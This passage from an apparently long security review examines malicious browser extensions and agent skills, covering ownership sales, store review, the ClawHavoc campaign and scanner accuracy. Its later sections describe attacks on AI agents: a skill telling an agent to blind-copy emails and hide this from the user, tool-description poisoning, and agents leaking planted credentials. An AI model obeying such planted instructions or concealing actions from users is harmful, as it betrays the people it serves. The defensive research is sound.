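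ModHeader came under suspicion five years after Nguyen's experiment with Infatica. In July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts get Google, Microsoft to pull trusted ModHeader* that Google and Microsoft had removed the extension, which had 1.6 million installs. It was sending the domains that users visited to an outside server, seemingly controlled by a Chinese actor. Nguyen had received several offers by 2021, but those offers are not evidence of a sale, and it is unclear who controlled ModHeader in 2026.

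### Would stricter transfer rules help?

The simplest remedy is for stores to tell users when an extension gets a new owner, which they already know because they process the transfers. Most users couldn't do much with that information, though. QuickLens's new owner appeared in the store as an email address at `doodlebuggle.top`, which looks odd but doesn't prove bad intent, and many transfers are as innocent as Morgaut's. A public record of transfers would be more useful, because researchers and companies that manage their employees' browsers could examine the next update from each new owner.

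Stores could also review an extension again after a transfer. The review would have to cover the buyer's updates, because on the day of the transfer the code is still the seller's. Closer checks for 60 days would have covered the malicious versions of QuickLens and seven of LayerX's eight extensions, but not those of The Great Suspender or the CapCut tool. Buyers who knew the rule could also wait until the 60 days had passed. Reviewers might also miss the malicious code. In QuickLens, Tuckner found, "the actual malicious code never appears in the extension's source files", because it arrived from the server later.

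Asking users to consent again when an extension changes owner would do more, because a buyer would get less for the money. Chrome already disables an extension until the user agrees if an update needs a serious new permission. If it did the same after a transfer, the buyer would keep only the users who accepted the new owner. Some would accept without reading, and honest new maintainers would lose everyone who ignored the message. That loss is easier to justify for an extension that can read every website than for one that changes the colour of a tab.

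A store could instead suspend updates for a few weeks after a sale. This would give researchers time to look into the buyer, but it would also delay security fixes. It would have made no difference to The Great Suspender, whose buyer waited four months before releasing an update.

The main objection to all of these rules is that a seller can avoid them by not reporting the sale. The seller can hand over a password or sell the company that owns the account. Google's *Share ownership* explains that a publisher on Chrome's store can invite new members, that an "item manager" can submit new packages, and that an admin can also manage the other members. A seller could therefore make the buyer an admin and leave, and the extension would still belong to the same publisher.

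That objection limits what the rules can do, but they are still useful. Someone who buys a password has to trust the seller not to recover the account, and the seller remains the registered owner of whatever the buyer publishes. Buying a company avoids those problems but takes more money and paperwork. Stores could also treat a new admin or a sudden change in an account's recovery details as a possible sale and apply the same rules.

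When QuickLens and LayerX's eight extensions were sold, their listings showed the change of owner. Researchers identified the sales from that change and would have missed a sale made by privately handing over a password, so these cases are little evidence of how common secret sales are. On balance, the best-supported measures are a public record of every transfer and renewed consent for extensions with broad access, though neither would have stopped the 14 extensions that the Superior attackers built themselves.

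### postmark-mcp, September 2025

In the best-known case of a tool server turned malicious, the original publisher made the change, not a buyer. Postmark is a service that companies use to send email such as receipts and password resets. A developer with no connection to the company published a tool server called postmark-mcp on npm, which let an agent send messages through a Postmark account. The first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every message to the publisher, without the sender or recipient being able to see it. Koi Security reported this in September 2025 and put the package at about 1,500 downloads a week. That figure includes repeat downloads, so it doesn't show how many organisations' email leaked.

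The publisher never changed, so no notice about a new owner would have gone out. The server also needed no new permission, because its users had already allowed it to send email and a blind copy is an ordinary part of an email. An agent that called the tool would have received a correct confirmation that the message had been sent. Unlike an update to a Chrome extension, the new version did not have to pass a store's review before it reached npm, where any configuration that named the package without a version number could install it.

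## How well extension stores catch bad submissions

The malicious versions of the Cyberhaven and Trust Wallet extensions both passed Google's review. These cases show that review can fail, but how often it fails is hard to measure because browser makers rarely release details of the submissions they reject. Outside researchers can study only the extensions that reached a store, and the most detailed account of those Google blocked before publication comes from Google itself.

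### How Chrome and Firefox review extensions

According to a June 2024 post on Google's security blog, machine-learning systems examine each submission to Chrome's store for suspicious behaviour and likely policy violations. An employee then looks at the images, the description and the publisher's stated policies. Depending on the results, reviewers may then study the code in depth. By this account, every listing gets some human attention, but a person may never read the code. Google's guidance for developers mentions manual review only for some submissions, presumably referring to this deeper check.

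Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024) suggest in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* that malicious developers avoid requesting access to all websites at once because doing so triggers an in-depth review. They found that harmless extensions often make this broad request, while extensions that Google removed as malware more often list Google's own sites one by one. A single set of 1,130 removed extensions with long lists of Google addresses accounts for part of this pattern, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

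Mozilla's reviewers, many of them volunteers, used to check each Firefox extension before publication, and developers could wait weeks. Since September 2017, submissions have gone live soon after passing automated checks, and human reviewers look at them later, starting with the riskiest extensions. Reviewers can reject a version that is already public. Developers who submit compressed or machine-generated code must also supply the readable original so that a reviewer can rebuild the extension and compare the two.

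Mozilla still reviews every new version of a small group of extensions before users receive it. Its staff choose these extensions for the Recommended programme, which began in 2019. Listings for other extensions carry a notice that Mozilla does not actively monitor them for security.

Publishing extensions before human review exposes the earliest users to anything the automated checks miss, but it lets a small team focus on the extensions that could do the most harm. The large academic measurements cover Chrome's store, so they can't show whether review before or after publication catches more bad extensions.

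### What Google caught from 2012 to 2015

In *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (2015), Nav Jagpal and colleagues at Google described WebEval, a system that analysed each extension's code, observed its behaviour in test runs and weighed the developer's reputation, with human experts checking the results. Over three years Google identified 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of all extensions submitted. The paper reports a 96.5% detection rate for WebEval, and Google removed half of the malware within 25 minutes of its creation.

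Fewer than 100 malicious extensions, about 1% of the malware, escaped immediate detection, but they reached more than 50 million users and caused nearly all of the exposure. A store can have a high detection rate and still put tens of millions of people at risk, because an extension that gets through can keep gaining users while it stays listed.

Unlike outsiders, Google had access to the rejected submissions. But it could count only the malware it eventually recognised, so the true detection rate may have been lower. The figures are also more than a decade old.

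### Extensions that came back after removal

Moreno and colleagues looked for extensions that resembled ones Google had already removed. They used the store's labels, which record whether the developer withdrew an extension or Google took it down, and whether Google did so for malware, a policy violation or a minor policy violation. By March 2024, 52% of the extensions in their collection had left the store, and Google had taken down 79% of those.

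Their tool, SimExt, listed the settings in each extension's manifest and the browser functions its code called. It found some of these calls by scanning the code and others by running the extension in a simulated browser. A language model converted each list into numbers, and the tool grouped extensions whose numbers were close together. The researchers treated a group as suspect if Google had removed at least one extension in it.

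The suspect groups contained 100,957 extensions. Google had taken down 72,699 of them, developers had withdrawn 11,237, and 17,021 were still in the store. About 86% of the 100,957 appeared after the earliest removed extension in their group. Moreno and colleagues conclude that Google lacked rules for blocking extensions similar to ones it had removed.

The 17,021 extensions are better treated as candidates for review than as confirmed violations. SimExt correctly judged whether two extensions were similar in 83% of 220 test pairs, and similarity doesn't prove a violation. The 65 largest groups contained about 2,400 extensions that were still available. Nearly two thirds of these were kiosk apps, old Chrome apps, repackaged Android apps or joke extensions that swap words on web pages. The researchers acknowledge that these types are difficult to judge without further inspection.

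Most of the reappearing extensions were not disguised malware either. In the same 65 groups, 83% of all the extensions replaced the new-tab page, usually with wallpaper of a football team, an actor or a cartoon. One publisher could produce hundreds by changing the pictures. Google explicitly banned such near-duplicates in June 2021 and later removed almost all of them from the largest groups.

Still, Hsu and colleagues found direct evidence that Google missed identical code. Nine screenshot extensions had the same background script. Google removed three of them for policy violations on January 20, February 11 and March 17, 2023, although none of the three had changed in the meantime. If reviewers had searched for the first extension's script, they could have checked the other eight the same day.

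Three years earlier, in 2020, Google had said it ran "regular sweeps" for extensions with similar techniques, code and behaviour, Sophos reported. Google said this after removing 500 malicious extensions in response to a report from outside researchers. The researchers had identified about 70 of them, with 1.7 million installs in total, and Google found the rest in its own search. The sweeps may have caught many other copies, but the screenshot extensions show that they missed easy ones.

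Google's policy also allows it to suspend publishers who repeatedly break the rules. Moreno and colleagues identified 6,156 publishers with more than one removed extension, and 663 of them still had at least one suspect extension in the store. These 663 publishers supplied 1,896 of the 17,021 candidates, or 11%. Hsu and colleagues describe a developer of new-tab extensions who had 1,041 removed as malware by May 2023 and still had 434 in the store.

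Spreading extensions across several accounts makes this kind of history harder to use. TechRepublic's *105K Chrome Installs Linked to Adware and Fake Google Traffic* reported in June 2026 that Socket had linked 152 wallpaper and new-tab extensions, published from 38 accounts, to hidden data collection and fake web traffic. A rule based only on each account's record could have treated the accounts as 38 small publishers.

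### Malware that antivirus engines had never seen

Antivirus companies could in principle provide a second check. Moreno and colleagues searched VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines, for the 5,647 extensions that Google had labelled as malware. VirusTotal had no record of 5,377 (95%) of them. At least one engine flagged 83 of the remaining 270.

The 95% figure counts extensions that nobody had submitted to VirusTotal, so it doesn't show how often antivirus engines miss malware. The engines did miss most of the 270 malware extensions they had scanned, but that sample is small and probably unusual. Google's malware labels may also contain errors. Among 90 popular extensions that had the label but were absent from VirusTotal, the researchers found no clear reason for the label in 29 cases. Others loaded tracking code from outside servers after installation.

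Either way, a lack of antivirus warnings is poor evidence that an extension is safe. It may simply be new to the service.

### How long malware stayed in the store

The later studies report far longer delays than Google did in 2015, partly because they measured different things.

| Study | Extensions counted | Time before removal |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2015 | Malware Google identified among all submissions | Half within 25 minutes of creation |
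| Moreno and colleagues, 2020 to 2024 | Extensions a daily crawler found in the store | Median of 282 days for malware |
| Hsu and colleagues, 2020 to 2023 | Extensions archived daily by Chrome-Stats | Mean of 380 days for malware after its last update |

A daily crawler would usually miss an extension that Google removed after 25 minutes, and would always miss one that Google rejected. The two later studies therefore describe the malware that got past the first checks. They don't show that Google's overall detection rate fell after 2015.

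For those extensions, however, the delays were long. Among extensions that Google took down for any reason, only 13% were removed within a month of the offending version's release, and 59% stayed up for more than a year. Some delays are understandable, since a wallpaper extension published in 2019 may not have broken any rule until 2021. But that doesn't excuse the delay for malware such as TeleApp, which remained in the store for 3,105 days after its last update before Google removed it.

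Counting from the last update can understate the danger, because earlier versions may have been malicious too. It can also overstate the danger if an extension's server began sending harmful instructions only after that update.

Hsu and colleagues added up the number of users each extension had when Google removed it. Over nearly three years, the total was 280 million for malware and another 63 million for extensions that violated policies. Anyone with two of these extensions is counted twice. The average malware extension had about 27,000 users, but three quarters of them had roughly 5,000 or fewer.

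### Under 1% of installs

Google also said in its June 2024 post that less than 1% of installs from the Chrome Web Store that year had included malware. This seems to conflict with the 280 million figure. Hsu and colleagues put the store's active users at 1.6 billion, counting a person once for each extension, so 280 million is 17.5% of the total.

The percentage is misleading because it divides a total built up over almost three years by a count taken at one moment. Google, by contrast, counted new installs. A user who installed an extension in 2019 and still had it when Google found malware in 2022 counts as an affected user but not as a new install in 2022.

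An invented year shows how much this matters. Suppose that the store handles 1.6 billion new installs in the year, and that Google removes malware with 100 million users, most of whom installed it in earlier years:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| New installs of all extensions | 1,600 million |
| New installs of the malware | 15 million |
| Malware as a share of new installs | 0.94% |
| Users who had installed the malware earlier | 85 million |
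| All users affected | 100 million |

Three such years would affect 300 million users, slightly more than Hsu and colleagues counted, even if malware never reached 1% of installs. This is possible because most of the victims in the example already had the extension, which can happen when malware stays listed for a long time or an extension becomes malicious after years of being harmless.

A huge number of installs could also reconcile the figures, but that is less plausible. If all 280 million users had installed the malware during the 34 months of the study, keeping the share at 1% would have required 28 billion installs, or about 10 billion a year, more than six times the number of active users. Google does not publish its total number of installs.

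Google's figure may also understate the true share. The company published it in June, less than halfway through the year it described, and could include only the malware it had found by then. If malware still typically lasted 282 days, much of what people had installed since January would not yet have been found.

Even a 1% share of malicious extensions is less reassuring for a user than for a store, because the user's risk grows with each extension installed. Someone who installed ten extensions, each with an independent 1% chance of containing malware, would have a nearly 10% chance of getting at least one with malware.

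### The 319 search hijackers

Extensions can also harm users without containing anything that a malware scanner would recognise. *Searchjacked* (Tuckner, 2026) identified 319 Chrome extensions that took over users' searches. Socket, where Tuckner now works, estimates that they had 13.4 million installs over a decade. Their publishers advertised them as PDF converters, search tools and product manual finders.

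Once installed, each extension changed the browser's default search engine. Searches went first to the publisher's server and then to Yahoo or Bing, which pay partners for sending them searches. The publishers could also see every query, often with an identifier that could link one user's searches over time (Arntz, 2026, *Fake PDF and search tools hijacked searches for 13.4 million Chrome users*). Their servers could have sent people to phishing pages, but Socket found no evidence that they had.

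Some of these extensions contained almost no code. Antipov (2026), in *319 расширений Chrome перехватывают ваши поисковые запросы*, describes one called Safe Game Search that used a standard manifest setting. A shortened version of that setting, with an invented address, looks like this:

```json
"chrome_settings_overrides": {
  "search_provider": {
    "name": "Safe Search",
    "search_url": "https://search.example/?q={searchTerms}",
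    "is_default": true
  }
}
```

Safe Game Search needed no extra permissions, background processes or scripts inside web pages. A reviewer could see from the package that it changed the search engine, which Chrome allows, but not what the server did with each query. Testing the server once would not have been enough to find out either. When researchers sent the same query six times through Predator Search, another of the extensions, they got four different results, including Yahoo, other search pages and an error.

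Most of the 319 extensions were unlisted, so they did not appear in the store's search. People reached them through advertisements, including some on Google's network, and then installed them from an official store page. Tuckner traced the publishers through the advertisements, their domains and the partner codes that Yahoo and Bing used to pay them. Tracing publishers this way does not require analysing code for malicious behaviour, and Google already holds some of the advertising records.

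Grouping related extensions would have helped here too. One publisher, Intango, had 111 of the 319 extensions, with about 2.2 million users, and a family called SecuryBrowse had 58, with about 4.9 million. Together they made up just over half of both the extensions and the users. Some of the 319 had been active since 2016.

Outsiders have found other large groups of bad extensions by watching what extensions do after installation. SecurityWeek's *Over 300 Malicious Chrome Extensions Caught Leaking or Stealing User Data* describes an analysis of network traffic that found 287 extensions sending out users' browsing history or search results. The full set of more than 300 extensions had over 37 million downloads. Some only sent the data over insecure connections, so the total includes careless extensions as well as ones that steal data.

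In November 2026, Woodhams reported in *Google quietly purged 362 shady Russian Chrome VPN extensions following TechRadar investigation* that copycats were still getting into the store even after Google removed 362 VPN extensions.

### Badges, ratings and install counts

Users who can't inspect an extension often rely on signs of approval on its store page. In December 2025, Urban VPN Proxy had all the obvious ones, with more than 6 million Chrome users, an average rating of 4.7 out of 5 from 58,000 ratings, and Google's Featured badge. Google gives that badge to individual extensions and has a separate one for established publishers with a verified identity and a good record.

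Koi reported that month that Urban VPN Proxy was copying users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other AI assistants. When a user opened one of these sites, the extension added a script that replaced the browser functions for sending and receiving data. The script copied the user's prompts and the assistant's answers, and the extension sent them to Urban VPN's servers. This continued even when the user disconnected the VPN and turned off AI Protection, a feature that warned users about sharing personal data.

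Version 5.5.0 added the collecting code on July 9, 2025, so existing users received it as an automatic update. Koi found the same code in three related extensions. The four extensions had eight listings across the Chrome and Edge stores, with more than 8 million users in total. Seven of the listings had a Featured badge.

Urban VPN had disclosed part of this. Its consent screen mentioned "ChatAI communication", and its privacy policy allowed it to use AI prompts for marketing analytics and to share browsing data with an affiliated data broker, BiScience. But its Chrome store page stated that it did not sell user data to third parties outside approved uses. The publisher, Urban Cyber Security, denies collecting conversations covertly. On December 3, 2026, a federal court in California registered a proposed class action against the company, according to Antipov (2026), in *Бесплатный VPN с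 двойным дном*.

According to Google's documentation, its team must review an extension before awarding the Featured badge. Koi concludes that a reviewer either failed to examine the collecting code or saw it and did not object. Google may also have awarded the badge before July 2025, when the code did not yet exist, and left it in place. The original reviewer would then not be at fault, but users would still have seen the badge on a version that nobody had approved for it.

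The extension remained popular after the report. Chrome Web Store's *Urban VPN Proxy* page listed a version dated February 12, 2026, and the same 4.7 average, by then from 60,200 ratings. The description no longer mentioned AI Protection, but that doesn't establish whether the collection had stopped. A later copy of the page listed an update dated May 21, 2026.

The unchanged rating shows how little new ratings can move an average based on many old ones. The extension gained about 2,200 ratings between December and February. Even if all of them had been one star, the average would still have been about 4.6 because of the 58,000 earlier ratings. Many people left those earlier ratings before the extension began collecting conversations, and they were judging whether the VPN worked.

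Hsu and colleagues also found that, across the store, a high user rating does not distinguish safe extensions from dangerous ones. Among extensions with ratings, the median score was 4.997 for malware and 5 for extensions with no known problem. About half of the malware had no ratings, compared with about a third of the extensions with no known problem. These figures don't measure how often users report extensions to Google, which is a separate action. A simple explanation for the high scores of malware is that most users can't see data leaving their browser, though fake reviews could also explain some of them.

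A high install count doesn't guarantee that an extension is safe either. A quarter of the malware extensions had more than 5,000 users, while three quarters of the harmless ones had 220 or fewer. Popular extensions aren't necessarily more dangerous in general, since attackers prefer large audiences and researchers are more likely to examine extensions that have them. The Color Picker – Geco extension, part of the RedDirection campaign, had more than 100,000 Chrome installs and a rating of 4.2, and TechSpot reports that some extensions in that campaign had Featured or Verified badges.

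BGR's *These Chrome Extensions Are Stealing Your Data* reports that some malicious extensions still had featured status after Socket alerted Google to them.

Of these signals, only a badge can show that reviewers inspected the code, and it covers only the version they inspected. Mozilla's Recommended programme deals with this by reviewing each update before release. Google could get much of the same benefit by withdrawing the Featured badge whenever an update changes what data an extension collects, and restoring it after a new review. Reviewers would still have to notice the change, but a badge from an earlier review would no longer apply to code written afterwards.

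## Reviewing agent skills and tool servers

Reviewers of browser extensions mainly have to work out what a piece of code does. Reviewers of agent tools also have to predict how a language model will respond to ordinary sentences.

### What a reviewer has to judge

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill that contains instructions to blind-copy messages to an attacker's address and forbids the agent to ask the user's permission or mention the copy. The postmark-mcp server did much the same with a line of code. A search for malicious code finds nothing in this skill because its instructions are in plain English.

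Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills and counted 632 security flaws in them. About 84% of the flaws were in `SKILL.md`, and 8.5% were in scripts. One publisher supplied more than half of the skills, using one template to make 85 imitations of well-known brands. These percentages therefore partly reflect that publisher's habits.

Reviewers can't reject every skill that gives the agent instructions, because that is what skills are for. A company might want a skill that copies every customer email to an archive, for example. Reviewers have to decide whether an instruction serves the skill's stated purpose and whether the user would expect it.

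Tool descriptions are the most important text to review in a tool server. In tool poisoning, a publisher writes a description that steers the model into doing something the user didn't ask for. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports tool-poisoning findings on 47 (11%) of the 414 internet-facing tool servers audited in July 2026. These findings come from an auditing tool and don't establish that the publishers meant harm.

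A tool's description can also mislead without containing any instructions. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) treats disagreement between a tool's description and its code as a separate problem. The cause may be innocent, such as a developer changing the code but forgetting to update the description. Reviewers can't compare the two without access to a remote server's code, and servers and their registry descriptions can change after listing.

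Reviewers can compare a skill's documentation with its behaviour, which Liu and colleagues consider the most productive single check. In 115 of the 157 malicious skills, they found capabilities that nobody could have inferred from the public description, most often connections to undisclosed network addresses. The check would have exposed a copy of a legitimate PowerPoint skill that added three lines to the 484-line original. Those lines told the agent to run a backup script, which sent the user's files to the attacker. A reviewer who read only the text could easily have mistaken the backup for a helpful feature.

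### ClawHavoc

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that became popular in early 2026, and ClawHub is its public directory of skills. Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, with an OpenClaw agent assisting and the researcher Oren Yomtov checking each finding. Koi identified 341 malicious skills, 335 of them from one campaign it named ClawHavoc. Underhill (2026) reported the results on February 3 in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub*.

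The ClawHavoc skills posed as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube tools and automatic updaters, among other things. Some had names that were misspellings or variants of "ClawHub". Their documentation looked professional but listed malware as a program users had to install first. On Windows, the malware was a trojan that could record keystrokes. On macOS, it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

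The skill packages contained directions for getting this malware, not the malware itself, so a reviewer who examined only the bundled code would have found little. The other six malicious skills used different methods. Two hid a backdoor among hundreds of lines of working code, and a supposed weather tool sent out the agent's credentials file.

By February 16, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones. Koi used its report to promote a scanner for OpenClaw users, but academic researchers later found the same pattern. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected and manually verified 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. Of these, 86% relied on a fake prerequisite, and 81% came from two accounts. The researchers started from public reports, many by security companies, so their collection is better evidence of how the attacks worked than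 of how common they were.

A check for near-duplicates would have exposed much of the campaign, as it would have exposed the wallpaper extensions in Chrome's store. Koi's list includes 29 skills named `youtube-summarize` followed by a random suffix. The 85 brand imitations that Liu and colleagues found elsewhere shared 26 identical lines.

### The scanning that ClawHub added

ClawHub announced on February 7 that it would scan every skill with VirusTotal, according to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*. OpenClaw says ClawHub packs each new skill into an archive and computes the archive's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents. If VirusTotal has no analysis for that hash, ClawHub uploads the whole archive.

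Antivirus engines then check the files, and a language model reads the skill, starting with `SKILL.md`, and summarizes what the skill would do. ClawHub automatically approves skills that the model rates benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily. OpenClaw called the system "not a silver bullet" and acknowledged that malicious instructions in natural language would not match any virus signature.

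By the end of May, ClawHub was using three scanners. VirusTotal checked for known malware, a static analyser searched code and text for risky patterns, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector assessed each skill's instructions and declared capabilities. A separate language model weighed their results and gave each skill a final verdict. Koc, Erichsen and colleagues published the results for 67,453 skills in *ClawHub Security Signals*. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they were studying their own organisations' tools.

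At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of the skills, but all three flagged only 0.69%. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by just one scanner. Some disagreement is expected because the scanners check for different things. SkillSpector, which flagged almost half of all skills, gave its maximum risk score to a skill that openly copied meeting notes to the user's computer using an existing login. ClawHub's final verdict was "clean". The score was a reasonable warning about the skill's access, but it was poor evidence that the skill was malicious.

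Koc and colleagues also argue that the scanners specialize. Of the 206 skills with a final verdict of "malicious", VirusTotal flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector only 6.8%. The SkillSpector figure is misleading because 192 of the skills had no SkillSpector result, and SkillSpector flagged the other 14.

Since a model produced the final verdicts, these data can't establish which scanner was right. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgment. Two annotators with experience in software security independently labelled 180 skills and then settled their disagreements. The scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the annotators thought needed human review, a broader category than malware. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so the percentages may not hold for the whole directory.

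### How many skills are malicious?

Liu and colleagues made the most careful attempt at a count. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two community registries and narrowed them down in stages:

- They searched for 14 suspicious patterns, using fixed rules for the code and a language model for the instructions. This left 4,287 candidates.
- They ran each candidate in an isolated environment with fake passwords and keys, and monitored its files, programs and network connections. Of the candidates, 762 did something suspicious.
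- Two researchers separately reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection.

The 157 confirmed cases are a lower bound. Liu and colleagues ran each candidate for at most 60 seconds and never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. When they rechecked 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, they found about eight attacks they had missed, which suggests roughly 80 among all the unconfirmed candidates. Another 93% of the sample contained triggers that had not activated during the test. They did not establish how many of those would have caused harm, so the true total could be a few hundred or several thousand.

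In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) asked how many scanner alarms were false. They collected 238,180 skills and found that scanners flagged from 3.8% to 41.9% of them, depending on the tool and marketplace. They suspected that many flagged skills looked dangerous only in isolation. For example, a skill that reads stored passwords is alarming by itself but makes sense inside a password manager's repository.

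To test this, they drew a random sample of 3,000 skills that two scanners had both flagged. They could download the surrounding repositories for 2,887. A language model compared each of these skills with its repository's documentation and code, and only 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious.

This is good evidence that most of the alarms were false, but an attacker can write a reassuring repository as easily as a reassuring skill. The model saw only short extracts from each repository. Two researchers checked a random sample by hand and judged all 18 available repositories benign, but a sample that small could easily miss a problem affecting one repository in ten. The sample also excluded ClawHub, where ClawHavoc took place, because its skills have no GitHub repository to compare.

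Holzbauer and colleagues also found the seven abandoned repositories mentioned earlier, which an attacker could seize to control 121 skills. The most popular of these skills had 2,032 downloads, and the median was 25. All 121 could pass a review of their contents, because the danger is that an attacker could claim the repository's name.

### Why the published rates differ

Other estimates are far higher than 0.16%. Unit 42, a research group at Palo Alto Networks, cites a finding by Bitdefender that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first weeks carried malicious payloads. The main estimates are these:

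| Who counted | When and where | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | January 2026, two community registries | Malicious behaviour confirmed by two reviewers | 0.16% of 98,380 |
| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | Early February, OpenClaw skills | Malicious payloads | About 17% |
| Koi | Early February, ClawHub | Malicious skills found in an audit | 11.9% of 2,857 |
| Koi | February 16, ClawHub | Malicious skills found by continued scanning | About 7.7% of 10,700 |
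| Holzbauer and colleagues | March, ClawHub | Flags from OpenClaw's own scanner | 41.9% of 14,244 |
| Koc and colleagues | May 31, ClawHub | Automated "suspicious" verdicts | 37.8% of 67,453 |
| Koc and colleagues | May 31, ClawHub | Automated "malicious" verdicts | 0.3% of 67,453 |

Much of the variation in these rates comes from differing definitions. An earlier study of the two registries that Liu and colleagues used reported security vulnerabilities in 26.1% of 31,132 skills. That figure includes careless mistakes and risky features, whereas the 0.16% figure includes only skills with proof of deliberate abuse. Similarly, Holzbauer and colleagues report that the security company Snyk found a critical flaw in 13.4% of 3,984 skills. According to Guo and colleagues, Snyk confirmed malicious payloads in only 76 of the 3,984, or 1.9%.

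The rate also depends on which directory is measured and when. ClawHavoc's 335 skills made up almost 12% of ClawHub when the directory was small. The same 335 would have been about 0.5% of the 67,453 skills in the May dataset, even if ClawHub had removed none of them. Koi's 11.9% is therefore plausible for one directory during an attack, but not typical of skills in general.

Scanner results also change over time. VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills that Holzbauer and colleagues checked in March, but 7.75% of those in the May dataset. A drop that large may reflect a change in the scanner, or in how researchers read its results, as much as a change in the skills.

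### Why most alarms are false

When malicious skills are rare, even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and a directory runs it on the 98,380 skills that Liu and colleagues collected. If exactly 157 are malicious, the results are:

- Correct alarms: 95% of 157, or about 149.
- False alarms: 5% of the other 98,223, or about 4,911.
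- Total: about 5,060 alarms, of which 149, or about 3%, are right.

At ten minutes per alarm, a person would need about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, to check them all, and the scanner would still miss eight malicious skills.

The 3% depends on the assumption that only 157 skills are malicious. With ten times as many, almost a quarter of the alarms would be right. But real scanners often wrongly flag far more than 5% of harmless skills. Guo and colleagues tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills, most of which they had generated and verified themselves, and 4,000 popular skills that they treated as harmless. The table applies the rates they measured to the same 98,380 skills:

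| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Total alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed scanner | 95% | 5% | 5,060 | 3% |
| Sentry, with language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 23,163 | 0.7% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 15,361 | 0.9% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 2,059 | 2.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 132 | 26% |

VirusTotal's low false-alarm rate partly reflects how the researchers chose the harmless skills. All of them came from ClawHub, which already used VirusTotal to block skills, so any harmless skill that VirusTotal had wrongly blocked was unlikely to appear in the test.

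A directory that blocked everything the Sentry scanner flagged would lose nearly a quarter of its harmless skills. If it showed warnings instead, users would see so many on harmless skills that they would have good reason to ignore them. Automated blocking makes sense for the clearest cases, such as known malware. The remaining flags are more useful for deciding which skills a person should review first.

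### What each kind of check does best

Static checks examine a skill without running it, usually by searching for known patterns. They are fast and work best when an attack leaves visible traces in code. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a static scanner that processed 142 skills a second. It caught 93% of test attacks that sent data to an outside server, but only 5 of 12 that relied on prompt injection, and the five it caught all included code.

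The scanner caught none of the 11 attacks that destroyed files, because ordinary cleanup scripts use the same commands. These groups are small, so the exact percentages are uncertain. When Chen and colleagues ran the scanner on the main text of 138,133 real skills, most of the highest-scoring skills were legitimate security tools.

Model-based checks use a language model to judge whether a skill's instructions and code fit its purpose. Guo and colleagues tested two scanners both with and without a model. Adding the model raised the share of malicious skills caught from 36% to 93% for Cisco's scanner and from 29% to 98% for Sentry's. It also increased false alarms on the 4,000 harmless skills, from 384 to 1,465 for Cisco's and from 548 to 937 for Sentry's.

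The improvement was especially large for attacks written as instructions. Cisco's tool caught 19% of those in static mode and 83% when it used the model. The choice of model also matters. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) reports detection rates from 35% to 95% across three models acting as judges.

Antivirus scanning is useful against a narrower range of attacks. VirusTotal caught 88% of the 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, more than four times its rate on the full benchmark. Most of the ClawHub skills delivered malware, and VirusTotal caught 99% of these but only 9% of those that stole credentials. A directory that tested scanners only on past attacks would greatly overrate VirusTotal.

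Run-time checks have an agent use the skill in a sandbox and record what happens. They can expose behaviour that neither the text nor the code makes obvious. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) describes a method that chooses tests to suit each skill's risks instead of giving every skill the same tasks. On 100 skills, the method caught 88% of the malicious ones, wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless ones and was 13 percentage points more accurate than the best static scanner. When Lan and Xiao repeatedly revised 20 malicious skills to avoid detection, the static scanners failed after one or two rounds, but the run-time method still caught 19 or 20 each time.

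A run-time check covers only the situations the testers try. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) warns against concluding that a skill is benign just because a sandbox run shows no malicious activity. Attacks on the agent's judgment are also harder to record. A script that steals a file leaves traces in the operating system, but an instruction to give biased answers affects only what the agent writes. Guo and colleagues needed a language model to decide whether such attacks had worked.

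The results also depend on which agent runs the skill. In a preliminary comparison by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 gave away a planted credential in 1 of 150 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 12 of 236. The two models faced partly different attacks, so this is not a fair ranking. Still, a skill that is harmless with one model may do harm with another, so a directory whose skills work with several agents would need to test each skill with more than one of them.

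Since each method misses different attacks, Chen and colleagues recommend using them in sequence. Static checks would select skills for a language model to examine, and a sandbox would be the last layer. This saves money, but the later stages can't catch an attack in a skill that the static checks don't flag. The researchers' static scanner caught only about 62% of the test attacks, so more than a third would never have reached the model.

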